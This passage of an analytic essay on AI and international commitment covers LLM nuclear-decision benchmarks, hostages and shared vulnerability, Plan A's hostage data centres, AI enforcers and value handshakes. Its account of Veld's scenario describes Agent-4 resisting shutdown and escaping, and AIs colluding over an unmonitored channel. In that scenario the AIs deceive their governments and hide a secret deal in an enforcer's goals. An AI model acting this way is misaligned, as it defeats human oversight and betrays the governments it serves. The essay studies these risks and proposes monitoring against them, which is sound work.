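Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found that models chose to use nuclear weapons far less often than Payne had found. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, with variations, and asked every question five times. In the scenarios about escalating a crisis, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, and to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent. These were single multiple-choice questions, with no opponent who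 fought back and no score that rewarded escalation, which may explain much of the difference.

The question format probably also hid some of the models' willingness to make deals. Two models declined to cooperate on arms control about 70 percent of the time. But when Jensen and colleagues added a "none of the above" option to a small sample of arms control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

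Inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression for states that delegate to AI. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

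The language a model reasons in can also change its answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same history of a fictional conflict, varying only the language. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. A rival deciding whether to rely on such an agent would need to know which language the agent would use, and even then might get a different answer the next time it asked.

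## Hostages and shared vulnerability as substitutes for trust

A hostage can support a promise even when neither side can predict what the other's AI agents will do. A party that would lose something valuable by cheating has a reason to keep the deal, whatever its intentions.

### When a hostage makes a promise credible

Under the deal that gives A 0.6 of the disputed territory and B 0.4, B could gain another 0.05 by seizing land that A wouldn't fight a war to recover. Suppose B first gives A a hostage worth 0.08 to B. If B cheats and A destroys the hostage, B ends up with 0.4 + 0.05 − 0.08 = 0.37, which is less than the 0.4 it gets by keeping the deal. A hostage worth only 0.03 would be too small, because cheating would still leave B with 0.42.

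A hostage must not be worth so much to its holder that the holder gains by breaking the deal. Suppose B gives A gold worth 0.12 to whoever has it. A gets 0.6 by honouring the deal, but if it keeps the gold, accuses B of cheating and goes to war, it expects 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.62, so the gold gives A a reason to start the war it was meant to prevent. A relative of B's ruler, worth 0.12 to B and nothing to A, is a safer hostage, because A would expect only 0.5 from breaking the deal.

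B also has to believe that A would carry out the threat. Harming the hostage doesn't bring back the land, and if it hurts A in any way, A may prefer not to do it.

Medieval rulers ran into these problems with noble hostages. In 1152 the English baron John Marshal gave King Stephen his young son William as security for a truce, then used the truce to resupply a besieged castle. According to a verse biography of William, John said he still had the hammer and anvils to make better sons. Stephen could not bring himself to hang the boy. In 1526 Francis I of France gave Charles V two of his sons and promised him Burgundy, then broke the promise once he was free. Charles held the boys until 1530 but never killed them, and France kept Burgundy.

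The economist Oliver Williamson analysed commercial hostages in a 1983 article. A supplier may refuse to build specialized equipment for a buyer who could later cancel the order, but the buyer can reassure the supplier by posting something it will lose if it cancels. Williamson noted that a supplier who wants the hostage may manoeuvre the buyer into cancelling. In his example, a king who loves two daughters equally should offer the uglier one, because the recipient will be less tempted to keep her. He also discussed Canadian oil companies that supplied each other with fuel in different regions, so that each depended on the other. This arrangement would stop working if one company built enough refineries to manage alone.

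### Leaving cities undefended

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 applied the idea of exchanging hostages to whole populations. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile-defence sites each, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors per site. Neither country could protect its cities from the other's missiles, so neither could start a nuclear war and expect to escape retaliation. Each government only had to refrain from building a shield, rather than hand anything over, and could use satellites to watch for the large radars that the other's shield would need.

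The treaty survived at least one serious breach. In 1983 American intelligence found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty. One radar could not have stopped an American retaliation, so the United States had time to complain. The treaty ended when the United States withdrew in 2002. President George W. Bush wanted defences against terrorists and smaller hostile states, which had never been part of the bargain. Shared vulnerability between two powers lasts only while both accept it, and a third party can change that.

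Nuclear weapons may still provide this kind of security in a race to AGI. Fearon argues in his chapter for Perry World House that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability, though it could spread weapons of mass destruction to more groups. If he is right, the country that wins the race would still have cities it could not fully protect.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence proposal from 2025, makes AI projects vulnerable as well. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those fail, by bombing data centres. To avoid a wider war, the proposal recommends that states say clearly how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

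MAIM needs no treaty, which makes it easier to start than most of the alternatives. But it requires a state to strike before its rival succeeds, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack. In the same Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps warns that prolonged uncertainty about how close AGI is will increase the risk of miscalculation. Under MAIM, a government that misjudged its rival's progress might bomb a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

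### Plan A: a deal between governments that expect cheating

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) goes further and proposes a full agreement between the United States and China. The nonprofit, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who also wrote about commitment races, released the proposal, called Plan A, on 9 July, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Plan A is a year-by-year story in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

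The proposal mainly addresses the danger of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve their successors. The two countries would ban this, publish nearly everything about how their companies train models, and let other companies and countries catch up. They would pause AI development for several years at about the level of top human experts, use those systems to work on AI safety, and transfer some authority to AI only at the end.

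Neither government has to trust the other's word. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the project, sets out how the controls would work:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, with inspectors from both checking that manufacturers sell only to licensed customers.
2. They find the existing chips, by methods similar to those in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The project estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent.
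3. They move nearly all the chips to licensed data centres, where each side can audit what the other is doing.

The monitoring equipment doesn't fully exist yet. Astral Codex Ten estimates that it would take one or two years to prepare. The summary of 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, puts the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars. Friedman is less hopeful in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, noting that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspections as not started or not on track.

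Smuggling could also make a count of chips unreliable. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that China might sincerely want a deal and still be unable to account for smuggled chips, which would lead the United States to suspect a secret project. He therefore favors either enforcing American export controls properly or repealing them.

### What a country could do with hidden chips

The project estimates that if China hid the missing 1.5 percent and used all of it to build a military AI, China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

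A rough calculation shows where a number like that might come from. Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) reports the project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. With 1.5 percent of the chips hidden, the remaining chips outnumber them by about 66 to 1. By that estimate, the hidden project would need about 19 years to do what the rest could do in one. If 5 percent were hidden, it would need about 8 years.

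Kokotajlo argues persuasively that anyone who thinks a small secret project could succeed within two years must also think the largest projects could do it within a month or two. Fear of cheating is therefore a weak reason to prefer an open race, because the faster a hidden project could move, the more dangerous the open race is as well.

The estimate is still uncertain, because the number of chips a cheater needs would fall. A hidden project could copy the research that Plan A requires everyone else to publish, and chips and algorithms keep improving. *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) acknowledges that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. To address this risk, the plan keeps the open projects moving so that they stay ahead of any hidden ones.

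### Putting data centres in the rival's reach

The deal would let both countries keep building data centres, and this creates a new danger. According to Davidson, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, an intelligence explosion that would once have lasted a year might take two weeks in 2033, or about a day in 2040. (A commenter replied that some experiments take a fixed amount of time however many chips are available, so a day seems too short.)

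Plan A therefore turns the new data centres into hostages. One method is a kill switch that would stop American chips from working unless they kept receiving codes from China, and vice versa. In case somebody finds a way around the codes, the United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. Either country could then send troops to seize its rival's data centres without attacking the rival's homeland. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips first to keep them out of enemy hands. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

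Kokotajlo is open to hosts other than Canada and Mongolia. He thinks host countries would agree in return for money, jobs and some influence over AI. Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient geography rather than as countries with their own interests. A host could also seize or destroy what was on its territory, so the two rivals would have to trust it to some extent.

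The chips are excellent hostages in one respect, because they are worth a great deal to their owner and nothing to a rival once destroyed. But a rival might still gain if the destruction improved its *relative* position. Davidson describes a 2040 in which the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power and China has 20 percent, with some older chips in storage on each side. If the two destroyed everything else, the United States would go from having less than twice as much as China to having ten times as much. An American government that cared mainly about its lead might find this tempting. The discussion below *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) includes the opposite suggestion, that China might trigger the destruction because its economy depends less on AI chips.

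### Would anyone press the button?

Davidson worries most that a country would catch its rival cheating and then do nothing. If the first country destroyed the rival's chips, the rival would destroy its chips in return. To stop the rival from rebuilding quickly, the first country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The fear of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other could therefore keep the victim from punishing a breach.

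Suppose China would lose 30 units if the data centres were destroyed and 100 if America came to dominate it. If destroying the data centres would certainly prevent that domination, China should do it when it thinks the chance of domination is above 30 percent. If its economy has come to depend on AI and the loss from destroying them has risen to 60, the threshold rises to 60 percent. The threshold is also 60 percent if the loss is still 30 but the strike has only an even chance of working, perhaps because the Americans have already copied their best model elsewhere. In either of the last two cases, American leaders could cheat safely if they expected China to put the chance of domination at 50 percent.

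Kokotajlo accepts that the losses would be huge and says this is intentional. If they were small, governments might threaten destruction over tariffs. He wants them to reserve it for something worse and handle smaller disputes with ordinary diplomacy. He admits that a country might bet that its rivals are bluffing and proceed to superintelligence, but he thinks even that would be better than the present race, because the world would have had several more years to prepare.

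This seems a fair defence of Plan A as better than no deal. It also means the hostages deter only breaches that the victim already considers nearly fatal. A country that advanced in ambiguous steps, or persuaded its rivals that its AI was probably safe, might never face punishment.

Davidson points out that taking a few days to detect a breach or debate the response could be too slow. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, which would make the threat more credible but revive the dangers of Dead Hand. Friedman adds that, unlike a submarine, a data centre within the rival's reach cannot survive a surprise attack and retaliate later. In a false alarm, each side might rush to destroy the other's data centres before losing its own.

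Davidson leans towards a different deal that would ban new data centres and let AI software improve slowly. If that deal failed, there would be less computing power to destroy and the race would be slower. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but prefers his own version, because a government cannot uninvent an algorithm the way it can destroy chips. More computing power would also let companies use safer but less efficient methods.

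### Verification doesn't decide who gains

Friedman mainly objects that technical verification doesn't settle how power is divided. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington might refuse it for that reason. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Inspectors can establish whether a country has broken a rule, but they can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as the balance of power changes.

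Kokotajlo replies that the terms are negotiable. In the current version, the United States gives up its lead in algorithms but secures an advantage in computing power, and negotiators could add or remove concessions until both sides were satisfied. He thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead. China may not want one either while its leaders believe time is on their side.

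Friedman is right that verification can't create a bargaining range if none exists, but that doesn't show that none exists. The range could be wide if both governments came to fear an AI race as much as Kokotajlo does. The harder problem is that Plan A itself shifts power towards China. Like Powell's declining state, the United States would have a reason to leave the deal while it was still ahead. Destroying the new data centres would restore much of the US lead in computing power, but China would keep the algorithms.

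*Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that the plan describes how each side could cripple the other's economy but has no procedure for settling disputes before that point. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree. The essay contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are supposed to produce different results from a plain contest of power. A member of the team behind the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and thought that even this loose arrangement would improve on the status quo.

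The team doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan. 80,000 Hours reports the team's estimate as a 5 to 20 percent chance for Plan A or something like it, while Friedman reports individual estimates of 3 to 15 percent. Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has since changed his figure. Even a signed agreement between the two countries might not last. Friedman cites the project's estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that it would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

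### Where talks between the United States and China stand

Official diplomacy is much less ambitious. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a resumption of earlier talks. Officials had first met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons.

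The first session under the new agreement took place in September, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi's state visit later that month, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

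The two presidents planned to meet again in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. A week beforehand, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the meeting would advance a dialogue on "superintelligence". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models and to have a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

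None of these announced measures limits how much computing power either country may use, opens a data centre to inspectors or puts anything valuable at risk. They could still reduce the danger of a misunderstanding. Xiao and colleagues warn that governments may find it increasingly hard to tell a malfunctioning AI system from a deliberate attack, and a prompt explanation might help. The talks may also reduce private information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

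Chinese and American analysts both recommend starting small. Xiao and colleagues think mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic systems will be difficult in the near term, and suggest concentrating on less sensitive subjects. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would postpone red lines and restrictions on releasing models until the two sides have built a minimum of trust. Friedman would begin with crisis hotlines, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. Kokotajlo thinks politics could move much faster after a shock. In about 100 war games his team has run, the United States and China quite often agreed to shut down AI development, but usually too late.

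## AI systems as neutral enforcers of agreements

Plan A leaves each country to punish the other's breaches. According to the 80,000 Hours summary, the plan has no worldwide regulator, and each government would supervise its own companies and let the others check. Davidson worried that a country might catch its rival cheating and do nothing, for fear of retaliation. A neutral enforcer, an AI system that no signatory controls, would decide in place of the wronged country whether to punish a breach.

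### Inspecting, judging, interpreting and using force

An enforcer could do several jobs, and the dispute over the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk shows how they differ. An inspector finds out what exists, as American satellites did when they spotted the building. A judge of disputed facts decides what the evidence means. The Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space, while American officials thought it was for warning of missile attacks. An interpreter decides what the terms allow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards. A holder of force makes the losing side comply. The treaty gave nobody that role, and the Soviet government took six years to admit the breach.

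Most technical work concerns inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as giving one party more confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. What happens after a violation is a separate question.

Human inspectors remember what they see, which is one reason governments keep them out. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI inspector that retains nothing. The two sides agree in advance on the model, its instructions, the data it may receive and the answers it may give. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely. The model reads the company's code and database, but it can answer only yes or no.

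An inspector like this might have prevented the war in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, where a country with a strong army kept inspectors out because they would have discovered its weak point. The model could have confirmed that the army was strong and revealed nothing else. But the two sides would have to limit the number of questions, because each yes-or-no answer can halve the possibilities. Twenty well-chosen questions could pick out one hiding place among about a million.

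Shumailov and colleagues accept that these guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, since nobody can prove that a model will read messy data correctly. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a first working prototype. It runs a language model inside secure hardware that hides the computation from the server's owner and signs a statement of which program it ran. A monitor then checks the answers for leaked secrets. But everyone must trust the hardware's manufacturer, and China would have an obvious reason to object to Duddu and He's examples, Intel and Nvidia, which are both American companies. Duddu and He also don't address side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as a chip's timing or power use.

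Each side could use its own AI to judge disputed facts. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that opposing political parties could each train a model to predict events accurately, then use interpretability tools to find what the model represents as true. If the two models gave the same answer, neither party could easily dismiss it as propaganda. This seems a good check on deliberate bias, but both models might have learned the same mistake from the same sources, and interpretability tools are not yet reliable enough for this.

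Forethought suggests that individuals making a deal could use a single AI model as their judge. They would choose the model and word the question before anyone knew the answer, so that neither party could tell which wording would help it. States could do the same with the terms of a treaty. One system would then rule on those terms for both states, whereas treaty-following agents interpret them separately inside each state.

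### Why nobody has built a world police force

States already use human judges to settle disputes, with mixed results. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and laying mines near the country's ports. The court had no way to enforce its ruling. The United States rejected it and vetoed a United Nations resolution calling for compliance.

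Governments have tried to create an enforcer with an army. The United Nations Charter of 1945 called for members to make armed forces available to the Security Council, but the great powers couldn't agree on the details, and no member has signed the necessary agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it expected the United States and its allies to dominate the authority.

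Forethought explains such failures by arguing that an enforcer powerful enough to be credible becomes the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Suppose countries A and B each have 10 units of military strength, and that allies' strengths add together. An enforcer with 3 units can protect either country, because together with the victim it has 13. But if A secretly takes control of the enforcer, A has 13 units against B's 10. A larger imbalance between the countries would also require a stronger enforcer. If A grew to 20 units while B stayed at 10, the enforcer would need more than 10 to protect B, and capturing it would be worth even more.

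Forethought gives no historical cases, but the Delian League is an ancient one. A group of Greek cities formed it in 478 BC to fight Persia, contributing ships or money to a common fleet under Athenian command. Athens soon used the fleet against members that tried to leave, and in 454 BC it moved the league's treasury to Athens.

### An army under AI command

Forethought suggests that the United States and China could jointly build an impartial military, strong enough to deter either of them from breaking a deal. AI systems bound to enforce the deal would control this military and otherwise keep order. Forethought thinks capture would be a much smaller danger than with a human force, because the two countries would design the AI together and could in principle make its motives tamper-proof and easy to verify.

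An AI commander has no home country or family to protect and no use for a bribe, and both governments could check that every copy matched the agreed original. But it is not easy to verify how a neural network will behave. Even a jointly designed system could have a flaw that neither country has noticed, and such a flaw is far more dangerous in an army than in a monitoring system.

A country might also exploit the force without changing the force's goals. The force would need bases, spare parts and sensors, and a government that fed it false data could cause an honest enforcer to act against the wrong side.

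Tamper-proofing is a further problem. In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin said it would be extremely unstable if all automated forces followed one general's instructions. Shulman agreed, and thinks such forces must be able to refuse illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them. He was mainly discussing coups. He wanted rival factions to audit the machines' principles together and approve them by a large majority.

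Two states could require both governments to approve any change to the AI system that enforces their agreement. They could then repair a fault that endangered them both, but if a fault favoured one state, that state could refuse to approve the repair. Letting nobody change the system would prevent tampering but make every fault permanent.

Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that some combination of methods could enforce a deal to share power. But it warns that the most promising AI methods might seem too strange or untested to the people who would have to approve them.

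### The argument of "Freeing Thucydides"

*Freeing Thucydides*, a self-described speculative essay posted on LessWrong in 2026, argues that powerful AI could let rivals reach a settlement of this kind, which would be in everyone's interest, though it is unclear when this might become feasible. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", in which a declining power fights a rising one whose promises it cannot trust. The essay credits the idea that AI could end such traps to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. An AI enforcer could punish cheating and receive secrets safely, so it would address both obstacles Fearon identified. For this to work, AI systems must be able to construct an enforceable deal, people must trust the systems enough to accept it, and the deal must be better than the alternatives.

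**AI systems can create enforceable deals.** The author thinks an AI controlling weapons could plausibly come with strong guarantees that it would follow fixed rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer. AI systems could also inspect each other's weights, hold them in joint custody or train a successor together.

The author argues that forbidding AI systems to bargain wouldn't prevent a deal, because leaders could bargain directly or use other systems, unless a country had bound itself in advance never to make one. The author also doesn't see opposed goals as a serious obstacle, since both sides would prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a costly fight. The exception, which the author considers "fairly contrived", is an agent that values its rival's losses for their own sake, so that the destruction caused by a war is no longer simply a cost.

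A milder version seems quite common, because governments often care about their power relative to a rival's. Suppose that in the territorial dispute each side subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. The shares for A that both sides prefer to war then range from about 0.57 to 0.63, instead of 0.5 to 0.7. If each subtracts all of the other's payoff, only a 60–40 split remains, and both are indifferent between that and war, so an enforcer cannot help them because neither gains from a deal.

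The author acknowledges that verifying the AI systems themselves remains difficult, but responds that concealment on a large scale is hard and that a deal requires only enough verification. The author guesses, without confidence, that sufficiently powerful AI systems could manage it. That guess is reasonable for a limited agreement, but much less secure for an enforcer that takes over both sides' weapons, since neither side could recover from a mistake.

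**People will trust the AI systems enough.** A leader who would never hand power to an AI today may think differently once AI runs much of the army and the economy. The author expects the systems that leaders already rely on to negotiate the deal and explain why it is better than the alternative. This may well be how leaders come to accept such a deal, but relying on AI doesn't show that their trust is justified. If nobody else can do an AI adviser's work, a leader might depend on its advice without being able to check it. A leader who trusts their own AI might also not trust an enforcer that a rival helped to build.

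A deal beats the alternatives, which the author describes as a preemptive war or being hopelessly outgunned within months. Faster change makes promises harder to trust, but it also raises the stakes, which increases the pressure to negotiate. A deal may not require superhuman AI. The author suggests that "a billion saintly human-level AIs" might be enough if the alternatives were bad enough, and that agreements could start small and expand.

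A commenter objected that the same pressure might lead to war, because rising stakes could make the prospect of losing intolerable. The commenter asked whether AI would improve coordination faster than it increased the risk of somebody taking everything.

The most serious objection is that a war or a decisive lead might come before the enforcer is ready. The essay acknowledges that one side might gain a decisive advantage while the rest are still building and testing the means of enforcement, but it gives no reason to expect the enforcer to arrive first. Faster work may not help if AI also raises the risk. Suppose an enforcer would take three years to build, and each year brings a 20 percent chance that a war or a decisive lead comes first. The chance of finishing in time is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. If AI shortens the work to one year but raises the yearly risk to 50 percent,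 the chance is 50 percent, almost the same.

### A scenario with three AIs and one enforcer

Steven Veld imagines such a race in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). The scenario is not evidence of what would happen. Veld had the deal hold largely because that was easier to model, and thinks the race could also plausibly end in world war. Kokotajlo found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic. The scenario is still useful because writing it forced Veld to work out what an enforcer would need.

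The story changes two main assumptions of an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. In this version, the leading American company has close competitors, and its AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down. Agent-4 has goals opposed to its developers'. It escapes, allies with the Chinese system Deep-2, and persuades more than a dozen governments to use it. The two systems gain control of weapons in several countries and help terrorists develop biological weapons. A third system, Elara-3, is loyal to the United States and would probably win an all-out conflict.

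In December 2027, after an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre, Agent-4 and Deep-2 secretly propose a settlement to Elara-3. They have little interest in Earth and want most of the rest of the universe. The three agree that Deep-2 will get 50 percent of space, Agent-4 25 percent, and Elara-3 25 percent on behalf of the United States and its allies.

This is generous to two systems that gave themselves only a 10 percent chance of taking over the world. Veld's explanation is that Elara-3 cares about the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, dislikes risk. The numbers can be made to fit by adding an assumption about war damage. Under Forethought's assumptions, a country with a 90 percent chance of winning everything should hold out for about 40 percent, but it should accept 25 percent if a war would also destroy 37 percent of whatever each side ended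 up with.

The three AIs then design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce two agreements. One is a public treaty among the United States, China and several other countries to limit AI development. The other is the secret division of space.

### Hardware and the year before the enforcer works

Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the AIs want new chips that can run nothing else. Making enough of them takes nearly a year. Until better monitoring is ready, the signatories rely on measures that inspectors can check by looking. They switch off about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can use them for training. The economy suffers badly. The new chips begin to arrive in the spring. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips, and a speed limit on AI progress has replaced the ban.

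The shutdown makes hidden chips more valuable. Intelligence agencies in the story hope that undeclared chips make up less than 5 percent of the total, which is a small share while everything is running. But once only a tenth of the world's computing power is switched on, a secret 5 percent would be at least half as large as everything running legally, and its owner could use it for training while the others could not. Plan A avoids this by letting the open projects continue.

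The transition to an enforcer is dangerous too. Anyone who distrusts Consensus-1 has to act before it controls most of the chips, so the last weeks before that point may be the most tempting time to attack. Throughout the transition, Agent-4 and Deep-2 remain ready to return to their plan for a takeover. Governments could reduce the danger by giving an enforcer its powers gradually, starting with inspection, but it would not deter a serious breach while it was still weak.

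Using special chips also shifts the risk of capture to the factory. Anyone who could alter the chips' design would control the enforcer, or could secretly exempt some chips from it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a real version of such chips, with mechanisms that would verify and enforce agreed rules without exposing either country's secrets. The design would be fully open so that both countries could audit it, but they would still need to confirm that the factory had followed it. Such chips could stop a forbidden training run, but they couldn't enforce agreements about military action, such as a promise not to invade.

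Veld writes that the measures in the story work only because people invested in them beforehand, and that writing the story made this kind of hardware research seem more important.

### Negotiators whose governments cannot check them

Elara-3 reports the whole bargain to the White House, which keeps it secret from everyone below the highest levels of the American government. Agent-4 and Deep-2 disclose the arms treaty to the governments they advise but leave out the division of space. Decades later, Consensus-1 upholds that division as planned, while Elara-3 helps the United States overthrow the Chinese government, which realizes too late that its own AI has betrayed it.

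Veld explains why the leaders accept Consensus-1 even though they cannot verify it. The leaders think the treaty is much narrower than it is, they are far less intelligent than the systems deceiving them, and they have few options besides war. The AIs have better grounds for trusting Consensus-1 because they designed it, but even they are not entirely sure they gave it the goals they intended.

*Freeing Thucydides* says people don't need to be involved in the details of a deal as long as they trust the AI systems that negotiate it. In Veld's story, the betrayal happens in those details. Two governments' AI negotiators could keep their promises to each other while colluding against both governments, which could lose everything. Better methods of commitment between AI systems would make such collusion easier. Loyal AI systems could also be dangerous. *Freeing Thucydides* points out that if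 the systems were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, those leaders could take everything from everyone else.

A government might ask several AI advisers to review a deal. Suppose each of three advisers has a one in five chance of giving misleading advice. If they err independently, all three will mislead the government less than 1 percent of the time. If they have made a private bargain, the chance could be as high as one in five, and the government would learn almost nothing from the fact that they agree. During the shutdown in Veld's story, the AIs all advise their governments to keep to the treaty.

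Governments could make collusion harder by allowing AI negotiators to communicate only through channels that people on both sides monitor. In Veld's story, Agent-4 and Deep-2 reach Elara-3 through a channel that nobody monitors. Governments could also require an enforcer to follow only published terms that are short enough for their own officials to read. But officials in the story could read the whole treaty without learning that the AIs had agreed to divide space, because the AIs put that agreement into the goals of Consensus-1.

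## Value handshakes, or merging two sets of goals into one

An enforcer such as Veld's Consensus-1 has to watch the parties because they still have different goals. Two AI systems might need no enforcer if they replaced their separate goals with a common one.

### Trade or merge?

The idea dates from at least 2008, when the computer engineer Wei Dai raised it on a mailing list about AI. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) begins with two companies that want to cooperate. A phone maker that buys screens from a supplier has to haggle over the price and enforce the contract, and some worthwhile deals fall through because neither company knows what the other would accept. Merging could avoid some of these costs, but a merged company has higher agency costs, the losses that arise when people inside an organization pursue their own interests. For example, the head of the screen division might exaggerate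 its expenses to get a bigger budget.

Dai suggested that AIs could merge without these continuing agency costs. Two AIs would build a third, designed to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, and give it all their information and assets. Every part of the new AI would serve the same goal, so it would have no equivalent of the scheming division head.

Others had similar ideas. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) suggested that AIs serving different groups of people might negotiate a shared utility function. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considered companies or states that build one AI to serve them both, and warned that states unable to agree on how it should behave might end up in an arms race.

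The blogger Scott Alexander called such mergers "values handshakes" in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a half-serious essay about God posted on April Fools' Day. In his example, humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens build one whose goal is thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet. A war would waste resources and might leave the winner too weak to face a third party. The loser might also destroy everything out of desperation. If both AIs know that the paperclip AI would win with probability 0.6, they could instead rewrite themselves as a single AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

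### What counts as a value handshake

In a value handshake, agents agree to replace their separate objectives with one compromise objective, which then governs everything they control. In Dai's version, the new objective is

U = wU<sub>A</sub> + (1 − w)U<sub>B</sub>,

where U<sub>A</sub> and U<sub>B</sub> are the original utility functions and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the agents negotiate. The weights are not the same as Alexander's 60–40 mix of products. An AI that valued each paperclip at 0.6 and each thumbtack at 0.4 might make only paperclips. The compromise may also need a more complicated form. Two months after his first post, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, pointed out that two rational AIs might be willing to merge only into an AI that broke the standard rules of rational choice.

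Dividing territory is different from merging goals. If the paperclip AI takes 60 percent of the galaxy and leaves the rest to its rival, each still wants all of it and so has a reason to cheat. AISafety.info's *What is a "value handshake"?* also uses the term for this kind of split. Trade leaves the same reason to cheat, because each side gives something up only to get something it values more. If the AIs merged their goals, the former paperclip AI would go on making thumbtacks even if nobody could check, because it would value them too.

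An agent might also adopt a rival's goals because the rival threatens to attack. This is closer to surrender than to a handshake if the new objective gives no weight to the agent's original goals. The distinction isn't sharp, because Alexander's 60–40 mix also reflects who would win a war.

### When one design serves both goals

Suppose AI A wants planets covered in forest and AI B wants planets full of libraries. If they divide the planets equally, each gets 0.5, where 1 is what it would get if it had every planet. But libraries can stand among trees. Suppose a planet designed for both has 80 percent as much forest as a pure forest planet and 80 percent as many libraries as a pure library planet. If every planet follows this design, each AI gets 0.8.

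A merged AI that weighted the two goals equally would choose the combined design, which scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. Covering every planet in forest would score only 0.5. The exact weights hardly matter, because the combined design is best whenever A's weight is between 0.2 and 0.8.

A and B could also reach 0.8 by trading. Each would keep half of the planets and promise to use the combined design on them, so each would get 0.4 from its own half and 0.4 from the other's. But if A planted nothing but forest on its half, it would get 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, while B would get only 0.4. If both cheated, each would be back at 0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the promises need enforcement. A merged AI has no half of its own to favour. Merging is therefore better than trading only to the extent that the trade is hard to enforce, and its advantage would be small if the two AIs could easily read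 each other's code.

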